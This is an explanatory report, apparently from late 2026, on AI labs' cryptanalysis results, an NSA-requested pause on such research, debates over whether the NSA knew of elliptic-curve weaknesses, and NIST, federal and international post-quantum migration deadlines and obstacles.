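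On December 3, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for the pause, which had at first looked like a company's own precaution. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. Two unnamed sources in the Geo News report say that Google's cryptography research also nearly stopped in November, and one of them says that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

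The same sources say the NSA may next want people in the AI industry to get government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and AI companies to limit what their customers can do. It may also want a first look at significant findings. The reporters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

The labs have already begun to limit what their customers can do, with safeguards against code-breaking that they announced on December 5. These safeguards also hinder legitimate work, because an engineer testing her own company's design asks a model many of the same questions as an attacker. They don't affect open-weight models from other countries, whose users can remove any safeguards.

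### Whether a pause helps

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that labs should disclose dangerous findings carefully, particularly when defenders need time, but objects to slowing discovery itself. She argues that cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open attempts to break it. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, and that others will carry on if American researchers stop. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

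Anthropic and OpenAI cited her on December 5. According to the unnamed sources, both had by then already paused the kind of research she was defending.

Soghoian puts the point more bluntly in the Geo News report: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Mowshowitz partly disagrees. Only a few companies have models that can do this work, so a government can slow it in practice by asking them to stop, and he thinks this would delay it by between a few months and a year or two. But during the pause, defenders don't learn what will break next, and the models keep improving at everything else. When someone resumes the work, several systems might be broken in quick succession.

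Neither of them dwells on a further drawback, the loss of evidence that the new standards are sound. The government is telling everyone to move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA as fast as possible, and the best such evidence would be a long, well-funded and unsuccessful attempt to break them. CIRG, the panel that reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers, asked the labs to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. It would be valuable to know that a lab had run ten thousand agents against ML-KEM for a month and found nothing, but silence from a lab that has stopped looking is not evidence that ML-KEM is secure.

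In podcast remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that making a new algorithm resistant means looking for attacks on it, and that those attacks may well apply to older algorithms. He still thought the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

Clearances would also exclude people, because many leading cryptographers are not American. One source in the Geo News report says some of them could have their own work classified and then lose access to it.

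The United States has tried to control cryptography before. int08h recalls that in the 1980s the NSA wanted a standing committee to review academic papers before publication, and that in the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Under those rules the engineer Phil Karn could export a book of cryptographic source code but needed a licence to send the same code on a floppy disk. The government relaxed the rules in 2000. They had failed partly because anyone with an ordinary computer could write the software. Research with frontier models needs very large data centers, so the new controls would be easier to enforce, at least until other countries' models catch up.

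### The theory that the NSA knew by 2015

All of this assumes that the findings were new to the NSA, but Wang suspects they were not. In his theory, the NSA had known since 2015 at the latest of an expensive but workable attack on 256-bit curves, and kept it secret to use for spying. The agency spoke up in 2026 only because AI models had shown that they could find the attack too, and the risk to American systems now outweighed the value of the intelligence. If he is right, the NSA and its allies may have been able to decrypt selected recordings of ordinary web and messaging traffic for a decade.

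The theory rests on four things the NSA did, each of which has an innocent explanation.

| What the NSA did | If it knew of a weakness | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped P-256 from its list in 2015 | It was protecting classified traffic | It merged two levels of security into one |
| Told vendors still on RSA not to pay for a move to elliptic curves | It was steering them away from curves | It was sparing them two migrations in a row |
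| Put RSA back on the list | It trusted factoring more than curves | Old equipment was lasting longer than planned |
| Opposed hybrids | It thought the elliptic-curve half worthless | It wanted simpler products |

The structure of the earlier list, Suite B, weakens the item that at first looks most suggestive, the removal of P-256. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) explains that Suite B had two levels, with P-256 for the lower one, presumably meant for Secret information, and P-384 for Top Secret. The successor list, CNSA 1.0, has a single level that covers everything up to Top Secret. The cipher AES-128 and the hash function SHA-256 also belonged to the lower level and disappeared at the same time, and nobody took that as a sign that the NSA had broken them.

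The lower standard that CNSA 1.0 sets for RSA still needs explaining. The NSA's explanation, which Wang quotes, was that some legacy systems "will be around for much longer than we had planned". It had made a similar allowance in 2010, when companies and agencies were slow to adopt elliptic curves. Koblitz and Menezes record that the NSA let them protect Secret information with 2,048-bit RSA, which has only 112 bits of security. The amount of equipment that uses RSA is therefore enough to explain the lower standard, without assuming that the NSA knew something secret about elliptic curves.

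Wang finds the advice to vendors equally suspicious. Quantum computers were nowhere near breaking RSA or elliptic curves in 2015, so he asks why the NSA would use them as a reason to give up on curves while keeping RSA. But the NSA was advising those who hadn't yet moved from RSA to curves. If Shor's algorithm would eventually break both, paying to switch was a waste. Burdges (2015), in the October mailing-list discussion *Abandoning ECC*, thought the NSA might have needed a public announcement to stop contractors from building new products on curves, and pointed out that this explanation required no attack beyond Shor's.

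Ray Dillinger suggested on that list, in a message quoted in *Abandoning ECC* (Maxwell, 2015), that the NSA might want people to stop using something it *couldn't* break. Maxwell noticed that the timing coincided with growing use of Curve25519. The same facts can therefore support both the theory that the NSA can break elliptic curves and the theory that it can't, so they do little to help choose between them.

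The argument from hybrids is the weakest of the four. A hybrid of a weak curve and ML-KEM is as strong as ML-KEM alone, so an agency that knew the curve was weak would have reason to be indifferent to hybrids, but not to campaign against them. Wang admits that the NSA could have rejected hybrids with Curve25519 and allowed those with P-384, and supposes that it didn't because it feared revealing too much. The NSA also accepted hybrids in December 2026, just when, according to this theory, its secret was becoming public.

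Wang's best question is why the NSA was confident enough to recommend P-384. New attacks usually improve, so an agency that had only recently heard of this one should have hesitated to recommend a larger curve of the same kind. The NSA's confidence suggests that it had known about the attack for a long time. This is a fair point, but VandeHei dates the private talks to the summer, which gave the NSA's mathematicians some months to study the problem. P-384 would also be strong enough for a stopgap even under the rumoured N/3 attack.

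### Menezes's change of mind

Alfred Menezes is a pioneer of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Wang says that he now suspects the same thing. This is interesting because he and Neal Koblitz, who helped to invent the subject, gave several reasons in 2015 to doubt that the NSA could break curves:

- Journalists and experts who had seen the documents leaked by Edward Snowden found no sign that the NSA was ahead of outsiders on factoring or on elliptic curves.
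- If the NSA had found an efficient general method in the early 1990s, it was hard to believe that nobody else had thought of it in two decades of trying.
- The branch of the NSA that promoted curves was the defensive one, which under its leaders of the time had a good record.
- The NSA would be foolish to promote a system it knew to be weak, because critics or enemies would probably find the weakness too.

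These are good arguments against the idea that the NSA had an efficient method from the start, but much weaker ones against the idea that it found a computationally demanding attack around 2010, after it had promoted the curves. Menezes's two views are therefore consistent. Snowden's documents also end in 2013. The second argument is also weaker now, because the labs have found *something* in widely used cryptography that decades of public research missed.

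His suspicion deserves some weight because few people know the subject better, but it is still an opinion about motives, based only on the public record.

### What earlier changes turned out to mean

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is the classic case. IBM designed the cipher in the 1970s with the NSA's involvement, and the government adopted it in 1977. Its key looked suspiciously short at 56 bits, and nobody would explain the choice of the S-boxes, the small lookup tables that do the scrambling. Many people suspected a back door in the tables.

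They were wrong about the tables. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker feeds a cipher pairs of messages with a chosen difference and tracks how the difference spreads. DES resisted it remarkably well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the designers had known of the attack by 1974, had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

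The critics were right that the NSA had weakened the key, although it had also strengthened the cipher against mathematical attacks. A declassified NSA history says the agency wanted 48 bits and compromised on 56. That left DES vulnerable to anyone who could afford to try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key this way in 56 hours.

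The removal of P-256 looks most like a smaller case, the replacement of a hash function called SHA, which the NSA designed and the government published in 1993. The NSA soon had it replaced with a version that added one operation, and said only that this corrected a flaw. Three years after the new version became a standard, two French researchers published an attack that worked on the original but not on the new version.

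Dual_EC_DRBG is the dark precedent. It is a random number generator, and programs use such generators to make keys. The standard fixes two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The generator holds a secret number s and does two things at each step:

1. It outputs the x-coordinate of sQ, with 16 bits removed.
2. It replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

Suppose someone chose the points so that Q = kP and kept k. She sees an output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recovers the point sQ. Dividing by k (modulo the size of the group) turns sQ into sP, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next secret. She can then predict every later output, including any used as other people's keys.

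Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013 the New York Times reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had put the back door there. Koblitz and Menezes note that the generator was about a thousand times slower than its rivals, so it seemed unlikely that many people would choose it. But Reuters then reported that the NSA had secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in a software toolkit.

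Such a back door suits a spy agency because only someone who knows k can use it. Any good mathematician could find and use a mathematical weakness in P-256, so the NSA would have had far less reason to want one in a public standard. But if the NSA discovered the weakness after the standard was in use, it would have had to choose between warning the public and exploiting it.

These cases make it believable that the NSA already knew, because they show that it has been more than fifteen years ahead of the public on an attack and has changed a standard without giving the mathematical reason. They don't make it likely, partly because people remember the unexplained changes that hid a secret and forget the ones that had bureaucratic causes. With DES and SHA, the NSA repaired the standard that everyone used, whereas in 2015 it removed P-256 from its own list and left the rest of the country using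 it. If it knew, its conduct was much worse than it had been with DES.

### The curve seeds

One version of the suspicion, that the NSA picked the NIST curves for a weakness only it knew about, has now been ruled out. The NSA supplied these curves, including P-256, in the late 1990s. They have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, and the NSA derived b by putting an arbitrary number, called a seed, through a hash function. This was supposed to show that the curves were random, but the NSA could have tried one seed after another until it found a weak curve. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) recounts that Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who made the seeds, remembered hashing a humorous English sentence but could not recall which.

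For the trick to work, about 2^209 of the 2^257 possible curves would have had to be weak, according to Matthew Green's summary of a calculation by Koblitz and Menezes, quoted in *Abandoning ECC* (Garret, 2015). That corresponds to trying about 2^48 seeds, since 2^257 divided by 2^48 is 2^209.

In October 2026 a team at Anthropic found where the seeds came from. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, checked the answer with his own program. Contrary to his recollection, Solinas had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tested its outputs in order. P-256 comes from the 1,842nd output of a run started on August 16, 1997, at 01:52:34 Universal Time.

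This leaves very little room for cheating. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or 2^26. Valsorda makes the generous assumption that the NSA could choose any of the first 16 valid curves from each second, which gives 2^30 choices. For the NSA to expect to find a weak curve among so few, about one in a billion of all possible curves would have to be weak, or 2^227 curves. About half of the valid seeds were never published, and nobody knows why, but the allowance for 16 curves covers this gap.

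Valsorda wrote that he would now recommend the NIST curves over Curve25519. Less than seven weeks later he concluded that P-256 was probably broken. These views are consistent, because the seeds show only that the NSA didn't plant a weakness in P-256. They don't show whether the NSA or an AI lab later found a weakness that affects honestly chosen curves.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

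If the NSA did find such a weakness, somebody had to decide whether to tell the public. The government generally makes such decisions about security flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. Officials from about ten departments and agencies then weigh the intelligence they could gather by exploiting the flaw against the harm if someone else finds it, and vote if they can't agree.

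The process became widely known after Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read keys and passwords from a server's memory. Soghoian recalls that Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known of the bug for at least two years and had used it, which the NSA denied. The White House said at the time that the process leaned towards disclosure, and the NSA later said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its review. Soghoian thinks the process leans towards secrecy. The NSA's figure doesn't settle the question, because the undisclosed nine per cent could include the most serious flaws, and the figure doesn't show how long the agency used the other flaws before reporting them.

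Soghoian also thinks the process probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics. The charter's definition supports him, because it describes a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components, and a faster way to compute discrete logarithms is a mathematical result. But another clause requires an agency that finds a flaw in an NSA-approved cryptographic function to report it to the NSA, which then submits it for review. The NSA had approved P-256 for classified use until 2015, so a lawyer could argue that a weakness in the curve belonged in the process.

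That would have been a weak safeguard here, because the NSA would have found the flaw, been responsible for submitting it, and received the submission as secretariat. Soghoian argues that a decision with such large economic consequences should involve people from outside the intelligence agencies. The reviews are normally classified, so even if one took place over P-256, the public would have no record of it.

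## NIST's response and the migration deadlines

P-256, ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST standards, so most American organisations would look to NIST to find out whether to keep using them. NIST did not sign the joint statement of December 2. It posted a short statement of its own late the next afternoon, but Soghoian noticed that NIST's home page and news pages did not link to it.

### The statement of December 3

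NIST (2026) wrote that it had reviewed Anthropic's latest results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned migrations, beginning with high-risk and critical systems. It also wrote that because AI is providing better analytic tools, it and other cryptographers should reconsider how long quantum-vulnerable encryption will remain adequate. According to Soghoian's summary, NIST is reviewing its older standards and will soon issue a more aggressive timetable for retiring them, but it had not published one by the end of that week.

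NIST doesn't name an algorithm. Its most specific term is "quantum-vulnerable", which covers RSA, Diffie–Hellman and every elliptic curve, so readers can't tell from it which of them the labs have weakened. Soghoian adds that the expression of confidence seems to concern only Anthropic's published lattice papers, and that NIST doesn't seem to address the undisclosed findings.

The lattice papers describe no attack on RSA or elliptic curves, so they gave NIST no reason to retire either sooner. NIST must have had something else in mind when it promised a timetable, which could be the undisclosed findings or just the general progress of AI in mathematics. Its wording fits general progress better, and it doesn't mention having received a briefing.

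NIST was also judging its own standards, so its confidence adds only limited evidence. CIRG had already reached the same conclusion about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and had supported it with a published estimate of the resources the attack would require.

### The timetable that NIST is about to replace

NIST had published the current timetable five weeks earlier, on October 27, in Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026), also known as IR 8547. NIST will deprecate quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Under NIST's definitions, an organisation may keep using a deprecated algorithm if it accepts the risk, but may not use a disallowed one to protect anything new. The five years in between are for lower-risk systems and older technology, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography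 After 2035* (2026).

In its November 2024 draft, NIST planned to deprecate algorithms with 112 bits of security, such as RSA-2048, after 2030. Those with at least 128 bits, including P-256, would have remained fully acceptable until 2035, as AppViewX's *A Closer Look at NIST’s Deadlines to Deprecate Legacy Encryption Algorithms* shows. In the final version, NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, so P-256 will stop being fully acceptable five years earlier than the draft had planned.

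The quantum threat explains this change well enough without the AI findings, even though NIST approved the final text on October 21, months after the labs and the government are said to have begun private talks. Shor's algorithm needs only a little more work for a longer key, so there was never much reason to give P-256 more time than RSA-2048.

The next version could reveal more about which kind of attack NIST has in mind. If NIST retires P-256 but lets agencies keep P-384 for longer, it is probably worried about a classical attack, because the larger curve gives little extra protection against a quantum computer. Retiring 256-bit curves before RSA-2048 would reverse the order in NIST's draft, but the quantum threat could explain that too, since Shor's algorithm needs a smaller quantum computer to break those curves than to break RSA-2048. A single earlier date for everything would not show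 which attack NIST had in mind, and NIST might choose one for that reason.

A new timetable would affect federal agencies quickly. In its June memorandum, OMB told them to align their migration plans with IR 8547 "or successor document", so NIST can change what they have to plan for without a new presidential order. The plans were due on October 22, five days before the final report came out. Agencies that met the deadline had only the draft to work from, and will now have to revise their plans a second time.

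### The federal deadlines

Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on June 22, requires agencies to use post-quantum key exchange on their most important civilian systems by December 31, 2030, and post-quantum signatures by December 31, 2031. The order covers "high value assets", which agencies designate under an OMB policy, and "high impact systems", where a failure of secrecy, accuracy or availability would do severe damage.

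The order does not set a 2035 deadline, though some summaries say it does. That date comes from National Security Memorandum 10 of 2022. OMB repeated it in the memorandum it issued two days after the order, but softened it by letting agencies consider risk and what vendors have on sale.

The NSA's early dates for national security systems are stricter. From January 1, 2027, new purchases must support the CNSA 2.0 algorithms. The later dates in the table are those the NSA had set by the end of 2024, and it allows exceptions to them.

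| Source | End of 2030 | End of 2031 | 2035 | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14412 and OMB's memorandum | Post-quantum key exchange on the most important systems | Post-quantum signatures on the same systems | All remaining systems | Civilian federal agencies |
| NIST's IR 8547 | RSA and ECC deprecated after this date | No separate date | RSA and ECC disallowed after this date | Users of NIST's standards in federal systems |
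| NSA's CNSA 2.0 | Equipment that can't run the new algorithms phased out | New algorithms mandatory | All systems quantum-resistant | Owners and operators of national security systems |

For everyone else, these dates are advice. A bank or hospital may plan by them, but these documents don't allow federal officials to fine it for using P-256 in 2036. The order directs agencies only to "assist" the owners of critical infrastructure with their plans. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, notes that the roadmap still matters to technology suppliers and to organisations that work with the government. A supplier that must build a post-quantum product for federal customers will probably sell it to others too.

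The order gives the council that writes federal purchasing rules 180 days, until December 19, to propose a rule requiring "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's standards, including all applicable post-quantum ones, by December 31, 2030. Read literally, that would require contractors to use post-quantum signatures a year before agencies must. But the December deadline is only for a proposal, and the council could change the details before the rule binds anyone.

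NIST itself must start a trial migration of some of its own systems by December 19 and finish it by the end of 2027. Cloudflare expects to convert its entire network in the same year, and Anthropic and OpenAI aim to finish some months earlier. Under the order, the federal work depends on Congress appropriating the money, while the companies can pay for their own migrations.

Agencies had not prepared well even for the older dates. EconoTimes cites an October 6 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. None of the 24 large agencies it reviewed had fully addressed the three preparatory practices it checked for.

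### Finished standards and backups

NIST has finished three post-quantum standards and says organisations can implement them now. Two are ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The third, SLH-DSA, is a signature scheme whose security depends only on hash functions, so a breakthrough against lattice-based cryptography would not weaken it. OMB calls it a "robust fallback", but it is slow to sign with, and its signatures take between about 8 and 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a P-256 signature.

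An organisation that stopped trusting lattice-based cryptography could still sign software updates with a finished standard, but it would have no finished alternative for key exchange. The planned backup is HQC, which NIST chose in March 2025 and said it expected to standardise in 2027.

HQC relies on error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. The sender adds errors on purpose, and the owner of the private key can cancel enough of them to repair the rest. To an eavesdropper, the code looks random, and nobody has published an efficient way to correct many errors in such a code. HQC's drawback is that an exchange sends about four times as much data as one with the smallest version of ML-KEM. The timing of this standard matters more than it did a year ago because CIRG has strongly recommended giving priority to systems unlike lattice-based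 ones.

Classic McEliece is an older code-based scheme whose public key is a disguised, highly structured code. In August, Ghoshal, Ishai, Jain and Sun published a classical method that can tell such a key from random data in quasi-polynomial time. Keyfactor, which sells certificate software, writes that nobody had found a method of this kind before, but sees no immediate consequence for the scheme's security. HQC doesn't hide a structured code in its public key, so the result doesn't directly apply to it.

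NIST is also evaluating more signature schemes, and researchers have started using AI models to test them. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took two HAWK-256 public keys and recovered keys good enough to forge signatures. This took a few hours on one server. HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that the designers had published as a challenge, and no deployed system used it. A separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical method.

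An open competition is meant to expose failures at this stage. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, then a candidate for the role HQC now has, in about an hour on a single processor core, even though cryptographers had studied the mathematics behind it for more than a decade. ML-KEM has withstood longer and closer study, but SIKE's failure is a good reason to finish HQC.

Besides a published standard, a federal agency needs a product that NIST has validated. CyberScoop reported that NIST had lost staff from the validation programme, and quoted an official who said progress on the queue had come "in spite of the loss". The June order requires NIST to speed up validation by December 19. Ivezic reports that IR 8547 confirms a way to validate hybrid key exchange, so agencies that want a hybrid can get approval for one.

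### Mosca's inequality

The usual way to decide whether a deadline is early enough comes from Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo. It uses three lengths of time:

- x, the number of years the data must stay secret;
- y, the number of years the migration will take;
- z, the number of years until an attacker can break the old cryptography.

The organisation is too late if

x + y > z.

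If messages must stay secret for x years and the migration ends y years from now, a message sent just before it ends must stay secret until year x + y. An attacker who succeeds in year z, before then, can read a recording of that message while it still needs to be secret. The traffic at risk is everything sent between year z − x and year y.

Suppose a hospital has records that must stay secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to migrate, and a suitable quantum computer is 15 years away. The secrecy period plus the migration time (x + y) is 18 years, which is longer than the 15 years until the computer exists (z), so traffic the hospital sends between year 5 and year 8 is at risk. If it finishes migrating in 5 years, nothing is at risk. The 2030 and 2035 deadlines are based on this situation, though no one knows the real value of z.

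If an attacker will have a working classical attack on P-256 in 3 years, the traffic at risk runs from seven years ago (year 3 − 10) until the migration ends in year 8. Hurrying still protects three years of traffic, but the hospital cannot protect the past seven years of traffic, which somebody may already have recorded.

For signatures, x is zero because a forger can't go back and change a finished connection, so the hospital is in danger only if y is greater than z. It had seven years to spare before the quantum computer, but it is five years late for the classical attack.

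If an attack breaks one family of algorithms but P-384 is still sound, the hospital can move to P-384 as a stopgap and then continue to post-quantum cryptography at its own pace. It would not have this option against a quantum computer. The table assumes that the stopgap takes one year.

| Attack | Hospital's response | Recorded traffic at risk | Years in which forgery is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
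| Quantum, in year 15 | Post-quantum cryptography by year 8 | Sent in years 5 to 8 | None |
| Classical on P-256, in year 3 | Post-quantum cryptography by year 8 | Sent from 7 years ago to year 8 | Years 3 to 8 |
| Classical on P-256, in year 3 | P-384 by year 1 | Sent from 7 years ago to year 1 | None |

The stopgap removes the whole danger of forgery, which is a good argument for Chrome's treatment of certificate authorities, regardless of what Google knows. It does much less to protect old recordings. It also doesn't change the first row of the table, so the hospital still has to finish the real migration by year 5 to be safe from quantum computers.

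Mosca's z is also less like a single date when the attack is classical. Cook estimates that the rumoured attack would cost about $100 million per key. At that price, a secret worth $100 million is in danger as soon as someone has built the machines. A secret worth $100,000 is not worth attacking until the cost has fallen by a factor of 1,000, which takes ten halvings, or 20 years if computing costs halve every two years. But a mathematical improvement of ten bits would also cut the cost by a factor of about 1,000, and an AI model might find one in an afternoon. An organisation that relies on being a poor target is assuming that nobody will find such an improvement.

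The migration time, y, is also discouraging. According to Pogorelec, NIST notes that earlier cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years. A transition of that length, counted from August 2024, when NIST published its first post-quantum standards, would finish between 2034 and 2044. The 2035 deadline was therefore already near the early end of that range before NIST promised to bring the timetable forward.

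### Britain, Germany, Canada and the EU

In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave much the same advice as the US agencies but took a calmer tone with ordinary users. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, had already announced it was reviewing the rumours about RSA-2048.

The dates of these governments go back to 2024 and 2025, and all of them rest on forecasts about quantum computers.

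| | First milestone | Most important systems | Remaining systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, civilian agencies | Plans by October 2026 | 2030 for key exchange, 2031 for signatures | 2035 |
| UK | Inventory and plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 |
| EU | National roadmaps by the end of 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035, as far as feasible |
| Canada | Departmental plans by April 2026 | End of 2031 | End of 2035 |

Canada's dates apply to its federal departments. The British and EU dates are guidance. The EU dates come from a roadmap that the member states agreed on and that each has to carry out. Germany follows this roadmap. In November 2024, Germany's BSI and its counterparts in 17 other member states had already called for protecting the most sensitive data by the end of 2030.

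The BSI differs from NIST more on algorithms than on dates. It has long recommended hybrids, and it approves FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece, two conservative schemes that NIST did not select. A German agency that followed this advice would be better protected if structured lattices were broken. The June order, by contrast, directs the State Department to encourage foreign governments to adopt NIST's standardised algorithms.

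The first steps look slow compared with what browser makers are doing. A British company that follows its government's guidance exactly could still be listing where it uses P-256 when Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities' keys on that curve in March 2027.

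## Why organisations struggle to find and replace old cryptography

Most people who browse the web already use post-quantum key exchange, usually without knowing it. Cloudflare, which carries enough of the world's traffic to give the best public measure, put support among its visitors at under 3 per cent at the start of 2024 and over 60 per cent in February 2026. By late September the figure was about 70 per cent of browser traffic, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026).

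Automated software has been slower than browsers to adopt post-quantum cryptography. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data and includes requests from bots, reports that 57.3 per cent of requests were protected from July to September, up from 32.0 per cent a year earlier. Bots, meaning automated software of every kind, made 35.5 per cent of all requests. If the rest came from browsers and 70 per cent of them were protected, only about a third of the bot requests were. This estimate is rough because the 70 per cent comes from the end of the quarter, but a lower share for bots makes sense. Browsers update themselves, while nobody may have touched a script that fetches exchange rates every night since the person who wrote it left.

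Cloudflare's customers are further behind. When someone visits a site that uses Cloudflare, the browser connects to Cloudflare, which often opens a second connection to the customer's own server, called the origin. About 15 per cent of origins supported the hybrid key exchange in September. GeekRadar warns against subtracting 15 from 70 to find how many visits lose post-quantum protection on the second connection, because the 70 per cent counts requests and the 15 per cent counts servers. If one server in ten supports the hybrid but handles 95 per cent of visits, most visits could be protected all the way. The low figure still means that a browser can correctly show a post-quantum connection while the data its user enters in a form travels from Cloudflare to the origin protected only by elliptic-curve cryptography.

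The charts in Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* cover only key exchange. Almost no public websites use post-quantum signatures, because Chrome doesn't accept ordinary certificates that contain them and the design meant to replace those certificates isn't ready. The early uses are where browsers aren't involved. For example, Cloudflare now supports post-quantum authentication on its connections to customers' origin servers, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS45*.

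### Why signatures are harder than key exchange

Upgrading key exchange requires only new software at both ends of a connection. Nobody has to issue a certificate or distribute a key in advance, and if one end is too old, the two sides fall back to the older method. A few companies could therefore carry out most of the upgrade. Browser makers shipped hybrid key exchange in routine updates, and Cloudflare turned it on for every domain it serves.

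Each upgraded connection is also safer immediately, whether or not others are upgraded. An attacker can't force a fallback just by deleting the hybrid from the browser's first message, because the server signs all the messages and the browser would notice the change. To hide the change, the attacker would have to forge that signature while the connection was being set up.

With signatures, by contrast, a stronger key gives a site no protection while browsers still accept the weaker kind, as with signal.org's certificate. Valsorda writes that "auth is secure only once you don't have *any* vulnerable anchors". An anchor is a key that a device trusts without further proof, such as a certificate authority's root key.

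Switching certificates to ML-DSA requires every device that checks signatures to support it, every certificate authority to issue certificates with it, and every server to install one. Every device must then stop accepting the old certificates. That last step provides nearly all the security, but it also cuts off anyone who hasn't finished migrating.

### Larger keys and signatures

Post-quantum algorithms are fast enough for most uses, but they send much more data. The sizes below come from NIST's standards and the definitions of the older methods.

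| | Older method | Bytes | Post-quantum method | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser's key share | X25519 | 32 | ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 |
| Server's reply | X25519 | 32 | ML-KEM-768 | 1,088 |
| Public key for signatures | P-256 | 64 | ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 |
| Signature | P-256 | 64 | ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 |
| Signature, national security systems | P-384 | 96 | ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 |

An ML-DSA-44 signature is 38 times as long as a P-256 signature but only about nine times as long as a 256-byte RSA-2048 signature, so organisations still using RSA will notice the change less. OMB's memorandum to agencies gives the length of ML-DSA signatures as roughly 1 to 2 kilobytes, but even the smallest version's signatures are longer than that. An engineer who used the memorandum's figure to size a device's memory would allocate too little.

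A few extra kilobytes can cause problems in systems whose designers assumed that messages would always be small, even though they hardly matter on a home broadband line. Internet packets usually carry at most about 1,500 bytes, and a browser's first message used to fit into one. With an ML-KEM key share, it often needs two. When Google turned on a hybrid key exchange for Chrome's desktop users in 2024, some servers and firewalls dropped the connection because their software could not handle a first message split across two packets.

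DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address book, has a similar problem. Operators try to keep its answers below about 1,232 bytes so that each fits in a single packet, but one ML-DSA-44 signature is nearly twice that size. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238* records that Cloudflare's public lookup service, 1.1.1.1, now checks such signatures anyway. Smart cards, door readers and medical implants are harder cases because some have only a few kilobytes of working memory. The NSA advises buyers to make sure new equipment has enough processing power and memory for future algorithms, but this doesn't help with equipment that organisations already own.

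### The six steps in the NSA guidance

The NSA guidance sets out what an operator should do, and gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists its headings. In plainer words they are:

1. Make an inventory of where the organisation uses cryptography.
2. Move TLS services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.
3. Set up certificate authorities and roots of trust that use post-quantum keys.
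4. Replace or reconfigure certificates and the keys that sign software.
5. Update software and firmware so that they can use post-quantum algorithms.
6. Decide what to do about systems that nobody can upgrade, and add monitoring that detects weak cryptography still in use.

Moving to TLS 1.3 is an early step in the migration because the standard hybrids work only in that version. The move is nearly complete on the public web, where TechnologyChecker's figures show that about 94 per cent of traffic already uses TLS 1.3 or QUIC, a newer protocol built on TLS 1.3. The systems still using older versions are mostly inside private networks, where Cloudflare can't count them.

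The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, says an operator can make some of these changes immediately by editing settings, but the rest require rebuilding infrastructure in phases over months to years. Some steps also depend on others. For example, a new certificate authority has to exist before it can issue new certificates. A badge reader whose firmware predates ML-DSA will reject an ML-DSA certificate, so its owner has to update the firmware before replacing the certificate, which reverses the order in the NSA's list. Products will move through the list at different speeds, and the organisation will have to run an old and a new certificate authority side by side until the slowest product is finished.

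Federal agencies may also have only a handful of vendors to choose from, even after they complete an inventory of their cryptography. The R Street Institute notes that as of September, only 16 post-quantum implementations had certification under FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules.

The sixth step is to accept that some old cryptography will stay. An operator who can't upgrade a machine can put it on a separate network, limit which computers may connect to it, and set an alarm for any connection that still negotiates an old algorithm. OMB is stricter with civilian agencies, telling them to identify systems that can't support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and to prioritise those systems for replacement or retirement.

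### Why nobody has a complete list

Old cryptography is hard to inventory because hardly anyone deliberately chose to use an algorithm such as P-256. A programmer writes a line of code that opens a secure connection, and a library selects the algorithm. That choice may change with the next version of the library. The same program may also contain a second library, with different defaults, that came with another component.

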